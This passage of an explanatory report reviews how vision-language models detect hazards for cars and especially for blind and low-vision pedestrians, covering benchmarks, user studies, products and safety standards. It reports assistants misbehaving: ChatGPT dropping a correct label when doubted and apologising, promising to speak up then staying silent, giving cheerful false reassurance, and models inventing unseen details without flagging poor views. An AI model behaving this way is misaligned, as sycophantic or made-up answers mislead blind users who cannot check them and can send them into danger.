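Many engineers combine the two kinds of system because they fail in different ways. In *Structured 3D Scene Representations Improve VLM Spatial Reasoning* (2026), Gemini 3.8 Flash was far better at using geometry than at extracting it from video. It answered 68.6 per cent of a sample of spatial questions correctly from video alone, and 94.8 per cent when it also received a text list of the objects with their true 3D positions and sizes.

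A car would not have a perfect list of objects. Grange and Glantz found that the detector, not the language model, limited the accuracy of their system's object size estimates. The system scored 0.97 with true bounding boxes and 0.61 with the best real detector, barely better than the language model without tools. In the Gemini experiments, leaving out an object that a question depended on removed two-thirds of the gain from the full list, while adding unrelated objects did less harm.

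This makes it risky to let a detector decide when the language model runs. *DriveVLM-RL* does this to save time, and when its smallest detector missed the distant pedestrian, the language model did not run on that frame. In one test drive, the language model ran on 65.9 per cent of frames with a larger detector, compared with 54.8 per cent with the smallest. *VeriFuse* (2026) instead uses a language model to arbitrate when detectors disagree about an object, and limits how far it can change the result. This design still misses objects that every detector misses, which a language model has a chance of reporting only if it also examines the images on its own schedule.

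## How well do they detect hazards for blind and low-vision pedestrians?

Blind pedestrians usually have no lidar or detector to correct a vision-language model's errors in judging distance. Researchers have tested models on counting obstacles, judging which one is nearer, giving directions, giving warnings without being asked, and deciding when to cross a street. Most of these tests use photographs or recorded video, and some of the most detailed ones cover models that have since been replaced by newer ones.

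### Six steps ahead, at one o'clock

A driver can ignore a 15-centimetre kerb until it is time to park, but a blind pedestrian can fall off it and also needs it as a sign that the pavement has ended. A white cane finds most kerbs but checks only the ground, so it misses low-hanging signs and overhanging branches, as Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a survey of 108 studies.

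Pedestrians who cannot see also need directions relative to their own body, often given as clock positions. Twelve o'clock is straight ahead and each hour is 30 degrees, so a bollard at one o'clock, six steps away, is about two metres to the right of the person's straight path. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Walk Well*, labelled 12,000 walking clips with clock positions and distances in steps. They defined six kinds of reminder, covering obstacles, junctions, the width of the path, oncoming people or vehicles, drifting off the path, and landmarks. The list came from trials in which sighted people guided blindfolded partners, but in a later survey 30 of 34 visually impaired people approved of it.

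In Kim, An and colleagues' *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025), six blind and low-vision participants wanted a brief overview first, then concrete directions and distances in metres or steps. General advice to watch out for cars did not help them. They disagreed about how much detail to include.

Long descriptions also take too long to hear. At 150 words a minute, a 20-word sentence lasts eight seconds, and a person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers 11 metres in that time. Even "Step down, four steps ahead" lasts about two seconds, long enough for the person to take those four steps. The model has to detect the step down earlier, or the phone has to start with "Stop".

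### Counting chairs a hundred times

Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Use of VLMs for Navigation Assistance*, tested the basic skills of models from 2023 and 2024 on photographs of chairs. In one test, they asked each model to count the chairs in eight layouts, repeating the question 100 times for each photograph. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Layout | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
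|---|---|---|---|
| 1 chair | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 2 chairs | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| 3 chairs, first layout | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| 3 chairs, second layout | 77 | 28 | 100 |
| 4 chairs, first layout | 98 | 3 | 100 |
| 4 chairs, second layout | 99 | 61 | 100 |
| 5 chairs | 82 | 83 | 0 |
| 6 chairs | 92 | 29 | 100 |

GPT-4o never scored below 77 per cent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet counted the chairs correctly every time on six layouts but always counted one too few on the other two, which were uneven, with a chair directly in front or off to the left. If the model overlooks the chair directly in front, a blind user could walk into it.

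A single round of questions would have hidden this pattern. A language model usually picks each word partly at random, so a single answer may be right or wrong by chance. Repeating the questions separates occasional mistakes from consistent ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 75 per cent and the small open model LLaVA-OneVision 76 per cent, but LLaVA-OneVision's answers to the same photograph often varied.

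The difference determines whether asking again helps. If a model is right with probability p and its answers are independent, the chance that at least two of three answers are right is:

p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

Taking a majority vote over repeated answers raises GPT-4o's lowest score from 77 to 87 per cent. It makes a model that is usually wrong even worse, lowering a score of 12 per cent to 4 per cent. A score of zero stays at zero, and a blind user who checks by asking again hears the same wrong number each time.

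The second test shows how a score of 12 per cent can arise. The models had to identify which of two chairs was nearer, and the researchers flipped two of the photographs left to right. The flip changes which side the nearer chair is on, but nothing else that should affect the answer. Each cell gives the percentage of correct answers for the two pairs of photographs.

| Model | Nearer chair on the left | Nearer chair on the right |
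|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100 and 99 | 100 and 100 |
| GPT-4V | 97 and 81 | 61 and 13 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 36 and 47 | 77 and 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77 and 30 | 12 and 12 |

GPT-4V and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured the left, and Gemini 1.5 Pro favoured the right. GPT-4o favoured neither side, but when the chairs had different colours it tended to identify the nearer one by colour, which does not help someone who cannot see the colours.

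GPT-4o also sometimes misjudged whether a seat was free. It was right every time when a coat lay on the chair or hung from it. With a laptop and a backpack, it was right 95 per cent of the time in one arrangement and 7 per cent in another.

Li and colleagues then asked the models to guide a user to an empty chair in classrooms and offices. Two students judged 390 answers from each model. GPT-4o did best, warning correctly about obstacles in 84 per cent of its answers, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 82 per cent. A hundred repetitions give a precise measure of performance on one photograph, but eight layouts of chairs are a small sample of what a pedestrian meets. The test used still images from a fixed camera, without motion blur or moving people.

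### Route guidance without sight

Judging directions is harder than checking a count, so Kim and colleagues built VL-GUIDE-S, a model that scores descriptions automatically. They turned what blind and low-vision participants wanted into seven criteria that sighted people could check against a photograph, including the accuracy of directions and distances, safety and brevity. Twenty-five sighted annotators scored the test examples, and GPT-4o mini scored the training examples. A sighted annotator can check that a bollard is on the right, but will find it harder to judge whether the description would be enough without the photograph. A high score is therefore only indirect evidence that a description would help a blind pedestrian.

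Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) tested in *VLAN* whether models adapt their guidance to the user. They turned videos of real places into 3D scenes and added obstacles. People labelled each route as passable, passable with a detour, high-risk or blocked for each kind of user. A low barrier might require a detour for a humanoid robot, be high-risk for a blind person and block a wheelchair.

Seven open models wrote guidance for 1,931 routes. An answer succeeded only if it met every requirement for its intended user. For blind users, it had to give the right number of steps and clock direction, state the risk, take blocked routes into account and avoid visual language. Guidance for the humanoid robot, which used metres and left or right, was closest to an ordinary description of a route. The table gives the percentage of successful answers.

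| Model | Humanoid robot | Blind or low-vision user | Wheelchair user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 48.3 | 26.5 | 33.2 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 7 billion | 27.5 | 27.6 | 20.8 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion | 38.9 | 43.6 | 9.2 |
| InternVL3.5, 8 billion | 36.5 | 37.5 | 34.7 |
| Idefics3, 8 billion | 43.8 | 11.8 | 0.4 |
| Molmo2, 8 billion | 52.3 | 13.1 | 28.9 |
| Llama-3.2, 11 billion | 55.8 | 18.3 | 7.5 |
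| Average | 43.3 | 25.5 | 19.2 |

Guiding blind users was much harder on average than guiding the robot, but three of the seven models did it as well or slightly better. The two best models for the robot, Llama-3.2 and Molmo2, were among the three worst for blind users. A developer who chose a model by its ordinary route descriptions could therefore end up with one that guides blind users poorly.

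Molmo2's guidance for blind users was the most similar overall to the reference instructions, scoring 0.781 out of 1, but it met every requirement only 13.1 per cent of the time.

A model must meet all five requirements to succeed, so its score can be low even if it usually meets each one. A model that met each requirement independently 85 per cent of the time would meet all five only 44 per cent of the time, close to Qwen3-VL's 43.6 per cent. The score also counts a wrong clock direction and an unmentioned danger as the same failure, so 43.6 per cent is not the share of hazards that Qwen3-VL found. The models' average success across the three kinds of user was 11 to 23 per cent on 30 routes filmed in real places, compared with 19 to 36 per cent in the reconstructed scenes.

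Wheelchair users need to know whether a gap is wide enough, whether the ground is firm and whether there is a kerb, which a cane user could step down but a wheelchair might not be able to cross. Qwen3-VL, which performed best for blind users, succeeded in only 9.2 per cent of wheelchair cases. The test covered advice to a person in a wheelchair but not the control commands and safe stopping distance that a self-steering powered chair would also need. Zandi and colleagues mention a more specialised approach, a YOLOv8 network that marks the edges of kerbs and pavements for wheelchairs and other mobility aids.

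### Stairs, drops and things that move

In *Urban Risk-Aware Navigation via VQA-Based Event Maps for People with Low Vision*, Valls, Tyrakowski and colleagues (2026) measured recall for each type of hazard on more than 4,800 street images from 89 cities. Each model answered yes-or-no questions about eight hazards, such as stairs, obstacles and damaged surfaces, with more detailed questions after each "yes". Qwen-VL found 91 per cent of stairs but 53 per cent of obstacles in the path. Gemma-4 found 74 per cent of stairs and 78 per cent of obstacles.

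Accepting a "yes" from either model would detect more hazards than using one model alone. If their mistakes were independent, they would find about 98 per cent of stairs (1 − 0.09 × 0.26) and 90 per cent of obstacles (1 − 0.47 × 0.22). The real gain would be smaller because two models often fail on the same dark or blurred image. The combined results would also include both models' false alarms.

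The system has time to run two models because it analyses street images before anyone sets out. It combines the detected hazards into a risk score for each image and colours each stretch of street on a map by risk. The simplest combining rule treats each hazard as an independent chance of harm, so risks of 0.5 and 0.4 give 1 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.7. The map can help someone with low vision choose a route with fewer stairs, but it cannot show new obstacles, such as a scooter left on the pavement that morning.

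A phone model could find the scooter if it were fast and accurate enough. In *Small yet Assistive*, Choudhary, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained a 500-million-parameter model to run offline on a phone. They first trained it to imitate descriptions of 9,646 videos that a larger model, Gemma-4-31B, had written in the style of professional audio description. They then rewarded it for giving directions, distances and warnings, and finished with a short round of training on 50 selected descriptions. The table gives the share of 458 generated descriptions that mention each subject.

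| Subject | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Obstacles | 77% | 96% |
| Directions | 29% | 100% |
| Distances | 45% | 100% |
| Moving hazards | 16% | 66% |
| Steps or other changes in level | 4% | 5% |

These figures come from counting keywords, so they do not measure how many hazards the model detected. The model should not warn about a step in a room that has none, and a false warning about a step raises the count. The 5 per cent figure is still worrying, because training greatly increased mentions of everything else that the model had rarely mentioned.

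Choudhary and colleagues attribute the gap to the training videos, most of which come from Charades, a collection of everyday activities at home. Stairs, kerbs and moving hazards are rare in them, so the model had few examples to imitate. They do not think the reward was the main cause, but they plan to add a reward for changes in level, along with more footage. The final round of training raised mentions of moving hazards from 17 to 66 per cent, while mentions of steps fell from 7 to 5 per cent. This fits their explanation if the 50 descriptions included many moving things and few steps.

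The 100 per cent for distances also needs caution, because a description counts if it gives any distance, right or wrong. The larger model's distances were visual estimates. In the published examples, the small model describes nearly everything in four different rooms as "approximately 1 meter" away. It has clearly learned to include distances in its descriptions, but there is little evidence that it can estimate them accurately.

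The phone version is too slow to serve as a hazard alarm for now. The model took 27 seconds to describe one frame on a mid-range Samsung phone, and a person walks 38 metres in that time. The same model took 2.4 seconds on an Apple computer, so much of the delay comes from the phone, where the software could use only the main processor. The developers say the system is not reliable enough for blind people to navigate safely on their own.

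Specialised sensors can miss drops too. In a trial that Zandi and colleagues describe, a waist belt with ultrasonic sensors detected 98 per cent of obstacles in front of the wearer but only 67 per cent of drop-offs. Sound waves spread in a wide beam and meet the ground at a shallow angle, so missing ground is hard to detect. A cane with two cameras has one pointed 25 degrees downwards and uses a small YOLOv8 detector to recognise eight kinds of surface, including holes and puddles. Its developers report an average precision of 0.92 for surfaces and a distance error of about four centimetres. Aiming a camera at the ground and training a detector on surfaces provides the information that the household videos lacked.

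### Warnings nobody asked for

A question-and-answer assistant helps only when the user knows to ask, and a person who is unaware of an open cellar hatch will not ask about it. The walking benchmark *mmWalk* (2025) contains 69,000 questions and answers generated by GPT-4o, but it does not test whether a model can decide when to speak without being asked.

*VIABench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested that decision with 47 hours of first-person video, 44 of them from visually impaired people. The videos average almost four minutes, compared with three seconds for the clips in *Walk Well*. Many of the *Walk Well* clips came from travel videos made for sighted viewers. Footage from blind people includes covered lenses, bad exposure and upside-down images, so a model must also detect when its view is unusable and ask the user to move the camera.

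Most vision-language models produce text only when prompted. Liu and colleagues therefore gave each model a fixed multiple-choice question about whether to issue an alert and, for every frame, read off the probability of the answer "alert". This way, the model can warn a user without writing a sentence for every frame. The benchmark tests unprompted warnings, question answering and step-by-step guidance, and the models had particular trouble with the warnings.

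Avoiding unnecessary warnings is as much a part of this task as giving necessary ones. A model that makes one decision per second and raises a false alarm in 1 per cent of frames interrupts the user 12 times in a 20-minute walk. Yuan and colleagues added a small separate network that decides when the language model should run. It judged the level of danger better than GPT-4o, scoring 0.505 against 0.430 on a scale from 0 to 1. Most of their other scores measure how closely the wording of a reminder matches a reference sentence, so they have the same weaknesses as caption scores in driving tests.

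### Deciding when to cross

Crossing a street combines several of these judgements. In *Is it safe to cross?*, Hwang, Kwon and colleagues (2024) used a four-legged robot to photograph crossings while one of them drove a car to create dangerous situations. Three researchers rated 55 images on a five-point scale. The lowest rating, −2, meant a car was approaching, and −1 meant no car was coming but the pedestrian signal showed stop. Ratings of 1 and 2 meant it was safe to cross.

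GPT-4V rated the same images, first without help and then with various additions. The rank correlation in the table measures how well the model ordered the scenes from dangerous to safe, where 1 is perfect.

| Input added to the images | Same rating as the researchers | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0.36 |
| Step-by-step instructions | 16% | 0.25 |
| Boxes round detected objects | 33% | 0.12 |
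| Outlines of detected objects | 45% | 0.28 |
| Arrows for movement between frames | 45% | 0.43 |

Random guessing among the five ratings would score 20 per cent. The arrows gave the best result overall, but outlines raised agreement just as much without showing movement, so motion alone does not explain the gain. With 55 images, the 45 per cent figure has a margin of error of about 13 points.

Exact agreement is a crude measure of danger because it counts all errors equally. Rating a −2 crossing as −1 leaves the pedestrian waiting on the kerb, but rating it 2 can send them in front of a car. In one example, GPT-4V without the arrows missed an approaching car but still rated the crossing unsafe because it saw the red signal; the same mistake at a green signal could have been fatal.

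GPT-4V dates from 2023, so these results are weak evidence of what models of late 2026 can do. Valls and colleagues use newer models for parts of the decision to cross, including whether a crossing has a signal, whether there is traffic on it and whether a vehicle is moving. But the answers are used to map risky streets, not to tell pedestrians when to cross.

A much smaller and older system recognises pedestrian signals well. Yu, Lee and Kim (2019), in *Street Crossing Aid Using Light-weight CNNs for the Visually Impaired*, trained a network only on pedestrian signals and crossings. It correctly sorted 96 per cent of 729 test photographs into five classes: red, green, green with a countdown, a countdown alone, and no signal. It ran on a phone at 16 frames per second, fast enough to check a signal several times before the user moves.

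The network also estimated the direction of the crossing, with an average error of 6.15 degrees. Over a ten-metre road, that error puts a person about 1.1 metres to one side, perhaps outside the painted stripes. About one in 20 of its "green" results was wrong. Audible signals give the same information more reliably, but many crossings don't have them.

The 96 per cent is not comparable with GPT-4V's 45 per cent, because reading a signal is only part of judging whether it is safe to cross. Hwang and colleagues based their ratings on moving cars, the traffic light for parallel traffic, the pedestrian signal and other people crossing, while the classifier reports only the pedestrian signal. If a driver turns across the crossing or runs a red light, the classifier still correctly reports "green". A safer design would require both a green signal and a separate finding that no vehicle is approaching,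 so that a mistake by either part would be less likely to send the user into the road.

### Local detectors and a cloud model

Where the software runs also affects how useful it is. In a small comparison by Zandi and colleagues, five participants used smart glasses to find and reach objects. They took 53 seconds on average with an open-vocabulary detector running locally, and 126 seconds with Meta AI, a vision-language model that runs in the cloud, on Ray-Ban Meta glasses.

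Part of the difference came from wrong directions. In one trial, the cloud model sent a participant to the wrong side of the room for about four minutes. With five participants and one product of each kind, the study cannot show that local detectors are better in general. It also tested reaching for objects, which a person can do slowly and safely, so it gives no recall or false-alarm rate for hazards. But the flipped chairs revealed the same kind of error, and a pedestrian at a kerb would have far less than four minutes to notice it.

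Combining the two kinds of system does not remove the errors. LLM-Glasses, another system in the survey, uses a detector to find objects and GPT-4o to choose a direction, which it signals by touch at the wearer's temples. In controlled trials, its decisions were right 91.8 per cent of the time with no obstacles, 84.6 per cent with stationary ones and 81.5 per cent with moving ones, which leave the user the least time to recover from an error.

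Other developers keep the language model away from urgent decisions. One hat-mounted device in the survey uses a simple distance sensor and a buzzer to warn of collisions and a large vision-language model to describe the surroundings. The buzzer can sound without waiting for the model to generate a description, but it does not indicate whether the obstacle is a wall or a person about to step aside.

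## What happens when blind and low-vision people rely on them?

Blind and low-vision people already use vision-language models every day, mostly to read labels, find objects and learn what is in a room. Google and OpenAI warn them not to depend on these tools to get around safely. But someone who asks what is in a room usually wants to walk through it, so describing a place is hard to separate from guiding a person through it.

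### Photographs, live video and glasses

Be My Eyes is an app that connects blind users by video call with sighted volunteers. Its AI feature, Be My AI, and Microsoft's Seeing AI both answer questions about photographs. The user takes a picture, asks a question and waits. With live video, the user doesn't have to take a new picture for each question. OpenAI added live video to ChatGPT in December 2024, and on 1 October 2026 Google launched Guided Vision, a mode of its Gemini Live voice assistant for blind and low-vision users.

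Smart glasses put the camera at eye level and leave both hands free. Meta is giving Vision Ireland 15,000 pairs of its Ray-Ban glasses, enough for every blind or visually impaired adult the organisation supports (Ben, 2026, *15.000 Smart Glasses für Blinde und Sehbehinderte*). American groups are giving away smaller numbers, including 20 pairs for veterans in Detroit (Lindblom, 2026, *Partnership gifts Ray-Ban Meta Glasses to blind veterans in Detroit*). Many recipients want the glasses for reading, which was the main concern of Charlie Haley, an 87-year-old learning to use AI glasses (Pittsburgh Post-Gazette, 2026, *Pittsburgh veterans with visual impairments offered a measure of independence*).

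Google designed Guided Vision for similar tasks. *Gemini Live's camera just became much more useful for accessibility* (Keverenge, 2026) lists reading tiny labels, finding a dropped earbud and describing an unfamiliar room. More than 1,000 testers from Aira, a service whose sighted agents assist blind customers by video, tried it before launch. InternetUA's *Google запустила в Gemini Live функцію для голосового опису побаченого через камеру* (2026) reports that Google warns against using it for navigation, safe movement or obstacle detection, or in place of a cane.

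Google says Guided Vision must not guide movement, yet the tool can ask users to move when the camera needs a better view. Digital Matters' *Guided Vision in Gemini Live* (2026) quotes Google's examples of these requests: "pan slowly to the right, tilt downward, or step back". A blind person who steps back moves onto ground that the cane has not checked.

When a user opened ChatGPT's live video, OpenAI's on-screen warning advised against "live navigation" and against decisions "that may impact your health or safety". *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (Chang, Natalie and colleagues, 2025) found that the warning vanished quickly and that screen readers, which read a phone's display aloud, could not reach it, so blind users were the least likely to receive it.

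Smaller vendors can make much bolder claims. BriteAI's *AI Glasses for Vision* advertises a guide to "walk safely and confidently" and lists stairs, crosswalks and obstacles among the things it describes. Google is also developing a separate project for blind and low-vision runners, *Running Guide agent*, which uses a phone strapped to the runner's chest to monitor the path ahead. Google presents it as a step towards running without a human guide.

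### Nine tasks with ChatGPT's camera

Chang and colleagues at the University of Michigan watched six blind and two low-vision people use ChatGPT's live video. Four of the nine tasks involved objects, such as choosing the chocolate bar with the most cocoa. The rest involved places, including finding an umbrella in a room, a lift on an unfamiliar floor and a sheltered bench outdoors. Two researchers accompanied each participant and stepped in when safety required it.

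ChatGPT did well when the object was still and in full view. It correctly picked the chocolate bar with 70 per cent cocoa over bars with 55 and 65 per cent. When glare hid a label, it told the participant to tilt the wrapper away from the light, after which it read the text.

ChatGPT did badly once people or objects moved. All eight participants tried to get a running description and none succeeded, although ChatGPT told the six who asked that it could describe things continuously. One participant asked it to speak up when the main label of a spice bottle came into view. It agreed, then stayed silent while he turned the bottle all the way round. Another participant asked "Do you see the umbrella?" eighteen times before finding it.

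Its directions were mostly wrong or unclear. It reported a staircase behind one participant where there was none, and told another to turn round when she had already turned. It sent a third towards a wooden door, explaining that it had assumed a lift was there from "typical building layouts". That assumption is a language prior, like those in the driving tests, but here the user could not see that the door was the wrong one.

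ChatGPT also gave up a correct answer too easily. It identified two spray bottles as ruby grapefruit, but when the participant asked whether it was sure they were not peppermint citrus, it claimed that the label read "peppermint citrus" and apologised for its "mistake". Its tone stayed cheerful even when it was wrong, with remarks such as "You're almost there! Just a few steps forward". One participant pointed out that somebody could hear this while about to step off an edge.

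Several answers made sense only for a sighted person. ChatGPT asked participants to read labels themselves or look for signs, and often kept doing so after they told it they were blind. "This was trained for sighted people but not blind people," one participant said.

The study had eight participants and reported no success rates, so it shows kinds of failure but not how common they are. It tested a version from early 2025, and other assistants may behave differently. In May 2025, a user of a forum for blind people wrote in the thread *Wo! Google Gemini live is getting close* that Gemini would keep describing the view if asked, but doubted that it would pick out obstacles during a walk.

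### Why a warning cannot wait for a question

ChatGPT's silence came from taking turns: after each answer, it generates nothing until the user speaks again, even if a kerb comes into view. The delay has three parts: the time T between questions, the time d before the answer starts and the time s needed to speak the warning. For a person walking at speed v, the model must be able to detect a hazard from at least this distance:

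distance = v × (T + d + s)

Suppose a person walking at 1.4 metres per second asks "Is anything in my way?" every ten seconds, and each answer starts after one second and takes two seconds to speak. In the worst case, a hazard comes into view just after a question, and the person walks 18.2 metres before the warning ends. If the system checked the view every second without being asked, that distance would be 5.6 metres. Asking more often also shortens the distance, but a person who asks every three seconds is talking or listening to the phone nearly all the time and can hardly listen to traffic.

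The ambiguity of silence is a worse problem than the delay. A silent smoke alarm has detected no smoke, but silence from a turn-taking assistant carries no such information. If the assistant has said it will speak up, though, users may treat its silence as an all-clear. The man with the spice bottle concluded that the label was unreadable, which did no harm. Someone who had asked the same assistant to announce steps could conclude that there were none.

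An assistant that talks constantly does not solve this either. In *Sighted by Default*, first posted in November 2025, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 blind and low-vision people, some of whom used Doubao, a Chinese assistant with live video. They found its running descriptions overwhelming and hard to act on. Zhao and colleagues trace this to an assumption that the user can see. Blind listeners have to hear a long description word by word, while sighted listeners can ignore most of it and glance at the part that matters.

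Ten of the 15 participants stressed that delay in a changing environment risks failure or injury. One wanted obstacle information accurate "to half a second", the time it takes to walk 0.7 metres. Another complained of the same silence as in Michigan. He had asked an assistant to tell him when it recognised a door, but he pointed the camera at the door for a long time and heard nothing.

Zhao and colleagues then built VIA-Agent, which talks continuously with the user but keeps to the user's current goal. Nine blind and low-vision people tried it for navigation and finding objects. They succeeded as often as with Doubao, but took 91.7 seconds on average instead of 116.7 and needed 4.3 exchanges instead of 5.9. This is more convenient, but it is only weak evidence about hazards, because a person can narrowly miss a branch and still finish a task quickly.

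### Checking an answer without seeing

All seven interviewees in Zhao and colleagues' study who had used AI assistants complained of unreliable answers. One said the AI used material from the internet to fill in what it could not see clearly, without indicating that its view was poor. These made-up details sound just like a correct description, so users need another way to check them.

Sakib, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users*, asked six American users how they do this. Their caution depended on the stakes. One double-checks anything the AI tells her about medicine but does not care whether a can holds Coke or Pepsi. Another scans the barcode first, then checks whether the AI's description matches. This is a strong check because a barcode reader and a vision-language model are unlikely to make the same mistake.

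Other checks are less reliable than they seem. One participant takes three or four pictures from different angles and believes the answer if it stays the same. This helps catch errors caused by glare or a bad view, but does little to catch a consistent mistake like Claude 3.5 Sonnet's miscounting of chairs.

Asking "Are you sure?" can even do harm. One participant liked being able to challenge the AI about a red shirt and hear it reply that, on a closer look, the shirt was maroon. But when the Michigan participant with the spray bottles asked a similar question, ChatGPT abandoned a correct answer. A model that changes its answers when users doubt them will change right ones as well as wrong ones, so a changed answer isn't evidence that the second is better.

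Users also tend to blame themselves for errors. "It's garbage in, garbage out," one of Sakib and colleagues' participants said, listing bad lighting and holding the camera too close or too far away. Users are sometimes right about this, but if they blame every error on their camera work, they will keep trusting a model that also fails on good pictures, and its developers will not hear about those failures. An assistant could help by reporting problems with the picture, such as poor lighting, separately from failures to identify the object. Guided Vision does part of this by giving spoken camera directions.

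### One invented statue in 605 questions

*NaviNote*, a prototype from the University of Wisconsin–Madison and the mapping company Niantic Spatial, had better conditions than a phone assistant on an unknown street, because Chen, Aleotti and colleagues (2026) prepared the site in advance. They scanned a fenced London square, entered its benches, steps and flower beds into a 3D map by hand, and attached spoken notes to places in it. The system located the user's phone on the map, usually to within a metre, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini answered questions using the map, the notes, the camera and the internet.

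Eighteen blind and low-vision people asked the system 605 questions. It answered 501 correctly, 13 partly correctly and 34 wrongly. In 39 cases the software misrecognized the spoken question, and in 18 it gave no answer. Chen and colleagues found one case in which a participant believed something the system had made up, and so was wrong about whom a statue depicted.

One in 605 is a poor estimate of how often people would believe a made-up answer. Only one of the 34 wrong answers was made up, and the participant appears to have believed it. Many of the questions were about stored notes, settings or known places, which left the models little to make up. The researchers could also recognise the mistake because they knew the square, whereas a person alone on an unfamiliar street who accepts a false description has no reason to suspect it.

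Participants in a study by Chen and colleagues also trusted wrong directions when the phone lost track of its position, and one stopped about two metres from the destination. The researchers had told participants shortly before they set out to walk as they normally would, for example with a cane, and to treat the instructions only as an extra reference. That warning was clearer than a line of text on a phone screen.

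### Beside the cane, the dog and the human helper

Vision-language assistants are best at tasks that canes and guide dogs do not perform. The table compares the aids that people combine. Mobility training teaches skills such as judging traffic by ear and following a wall or kerb.

| Aid | Acts without a question? | What it contributes | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| White cane | Yes | Kerbs, steps and objects on the ground, about a metre ahead | Branches and signs at head height |
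| Guide dog | Yes | Leads the handler round obstacles and stops at kerbs | Cannot read signs or explain a new place |
| Mobility training | Yes | Direction, traffic and landmarks by sound and touch | Places with few sounds or edges to follow |
| Remote human helper | Yes | Describes the scene and can admit doubt | Cost, availability and privacy |
| Live-video assistant | Not reliably | Names objects, reads signs and labels | Errors that sound like correct answers |

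Participants in Michigan divided the work this way without being told to. In hallways, where they used canes, they seldom asked about obstacles the cane would find and instead asked about lifts and signs. One woman with a little usable vision asked ChatGPT where the front door was. It told her to head for the bright area, and she did, while listening for people coming in. Her sight and hearing could each have exposed a wrong answer. Another participant called such tools "aids to mobility" that would never replace human mobility skills.

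The assistant may be most useful at the end of a journey, where a cane can make the approach safer but can't tell its user which shop they have reached. Thirteen of the 15 people Zhao and colleagues interviewed had trouble finding the right entrance after satellite navigation had brought them to the address. One described arriving among 20 shops with no way to tell which was the one she wanted.

Other aids reduce the danger only where they cover the assistant's errors:

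chance of an uncaught error = chance the assistant is wrong × chance nothing else catches it

Suppose an assistant wrongly reports a clear path for one obstacle in 20, and a cane misses one ground obstacle in 20. If these errors are independent, both miss the same ground obstacle about one time in 400. A cane doesn't detect branches at head height, so the figure for those stays at one in 20. If hearing "the path is clear" leads someone to sweep the cane less carefully, the errors are no longer independent, and both will miss the same ground obstacle more often than one time in 400.

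NaviNote's designers attached safety notes to fixed places, so it could warn about branches without relying on a model to detect them. The phone vibrated and played a note automatically when the user came within 1.5 metres of its location. Four participants singled out the warnings about overhanging obstacles as useful. However, someone walking at 1.4 metres per second would get only about a second's warning, and fixed notes miss new obstacles, as do the street risk maps in the previous section.

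### Doubt, few words, open ears and a person to call

Users want to hear when the system is unsure. One Michigan participant said, "Rather to have no information at all than misleading information." VIA-Agent is meant to signal its uncertainty. It states things it is confident about, adds a phrase such as "I think" to important but uncertain ones, and drops the rest. This suits a search for a shop, but it could be dangerous for hazards, because a faint sign of an open hatch may deserve a warning more than a clear view of a bench. The rule also works only if the model's confidence matches how often it is right.

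Blind and low-vision users also want shorter answers. *AI can describe a picture* (Mirchandani, 2026) reports a University of Maryland study that found Be My AI often gives long answers instead of the detail the user needs. A participant in Sakib and colleagues' study suggested a short description first, with an option to hear more. A hard limit on length is not enough. VIA-Agent's 128-token limit still allows very roughly 95 English words, or nearly 40 seconds of speech.

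Fourteen of the 15 people Zhao and colleagues interviewed wanted audio that leaves their ears open to the street. Most NaviNote participants wore bone-conduction earphones, which pass sound through the skull and leave the ear canal free. *Google Gemini features for users with a vision impairment*, from the British charity Guide Dogs, shows a man using a pair with Gemini Live. Even with open ears, a person paying attention to a spoken sentence may miss a quiet car. Vibration avoids that problem, and the interviewees thought it suitable for simple alerts.

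When the stakes are high and the AI "is acting weird", one of Sakib and colleagues' participants hangs up and calls a human volunteer. A good handover connects the user to someone who can see through the camera. ChatGPT instead told a Michigan participant to check a sign or "ask someone nearby", which she said could make a blind person feel dismissed. A human helper can resolve doubtful answers, but even a quick call takes too long for sudden hazards such as an approaching cyclist.

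### What people gain and what could hurt them

The gain in independence is substantial. In the London square, 14 of 16 people reached their destination with NaviNote, compared with 6 of 16 using TapTapSee, an app that describes photographs. Eight of the 18 participants valued not having to ask others for help, and 14 would feel comfortable exploring alone with NaviNote. One woman said she was afraid of leaving her house and being unable to find it again, because the houses all look and feel the same from outside. The risks of relying on these systems should be weighed against what people lose by staying at home.

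Whether a use is worth the risk depends on whether the user can discover an error in time. A wrong answer about a menu does little harm. Wrong directions to a doorway mean some extra walking, provided the user's cane finds any steps on the way. If an assistant wrongly reports that no car is coming, the user may have only the sound of the engine as a warning, and electric cars are quiet at low speed. The evidence supports using assistants, with ordinary care, to read menus and find doorways, but gives no good reason to rely on them to tell whether a car is coming.

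Neither the Michigan study nor the NaviNote trial reports an injury. Together they cover 26 people and roughly 60 hours of sessions, much of it spent on tutorials, interviews and objects held in the hand. Researchers walked beside the participants, and the London square had a fence and no traffic. The absence of injuries shows that people can try these tools safely under supervision, but it is very little evidence of how safe a person would be using them alone at a junction.

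Neither study looked for injuries among people who use these products at home and in the street, so we can't conclude from them that nobody has been hurt. Even a lack of known injuries would be weak evidence of safety, because a blind person who trips after a wrong description will usually leave no record of it, and may well conclude that they were holding the phone badly. By contrast, when the Waymo car struck a child in Santa Monica, its sensors recorded the collision and federal investigators examined it.

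## What do safety standards require of a hazard detector in a car or a walking aid?

Safety standards require a carmaker to argue, with evidence, that a hazard detector is acceptably safe, but a developer can release an assistant for blind pedestrians without testing whether it detects a kerb.

Five documents matter most for cars. Four are published by ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, and the fifth by UL, an American standards organisation. They are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory.

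| Document | Question | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | What if a part breaks? | Electrical and electronic systems in production road vehicles |
| ISO 21448 | What if nothing breaks, but the system is not good enough? | Vehicle functions that depend on sensing the surroundings |
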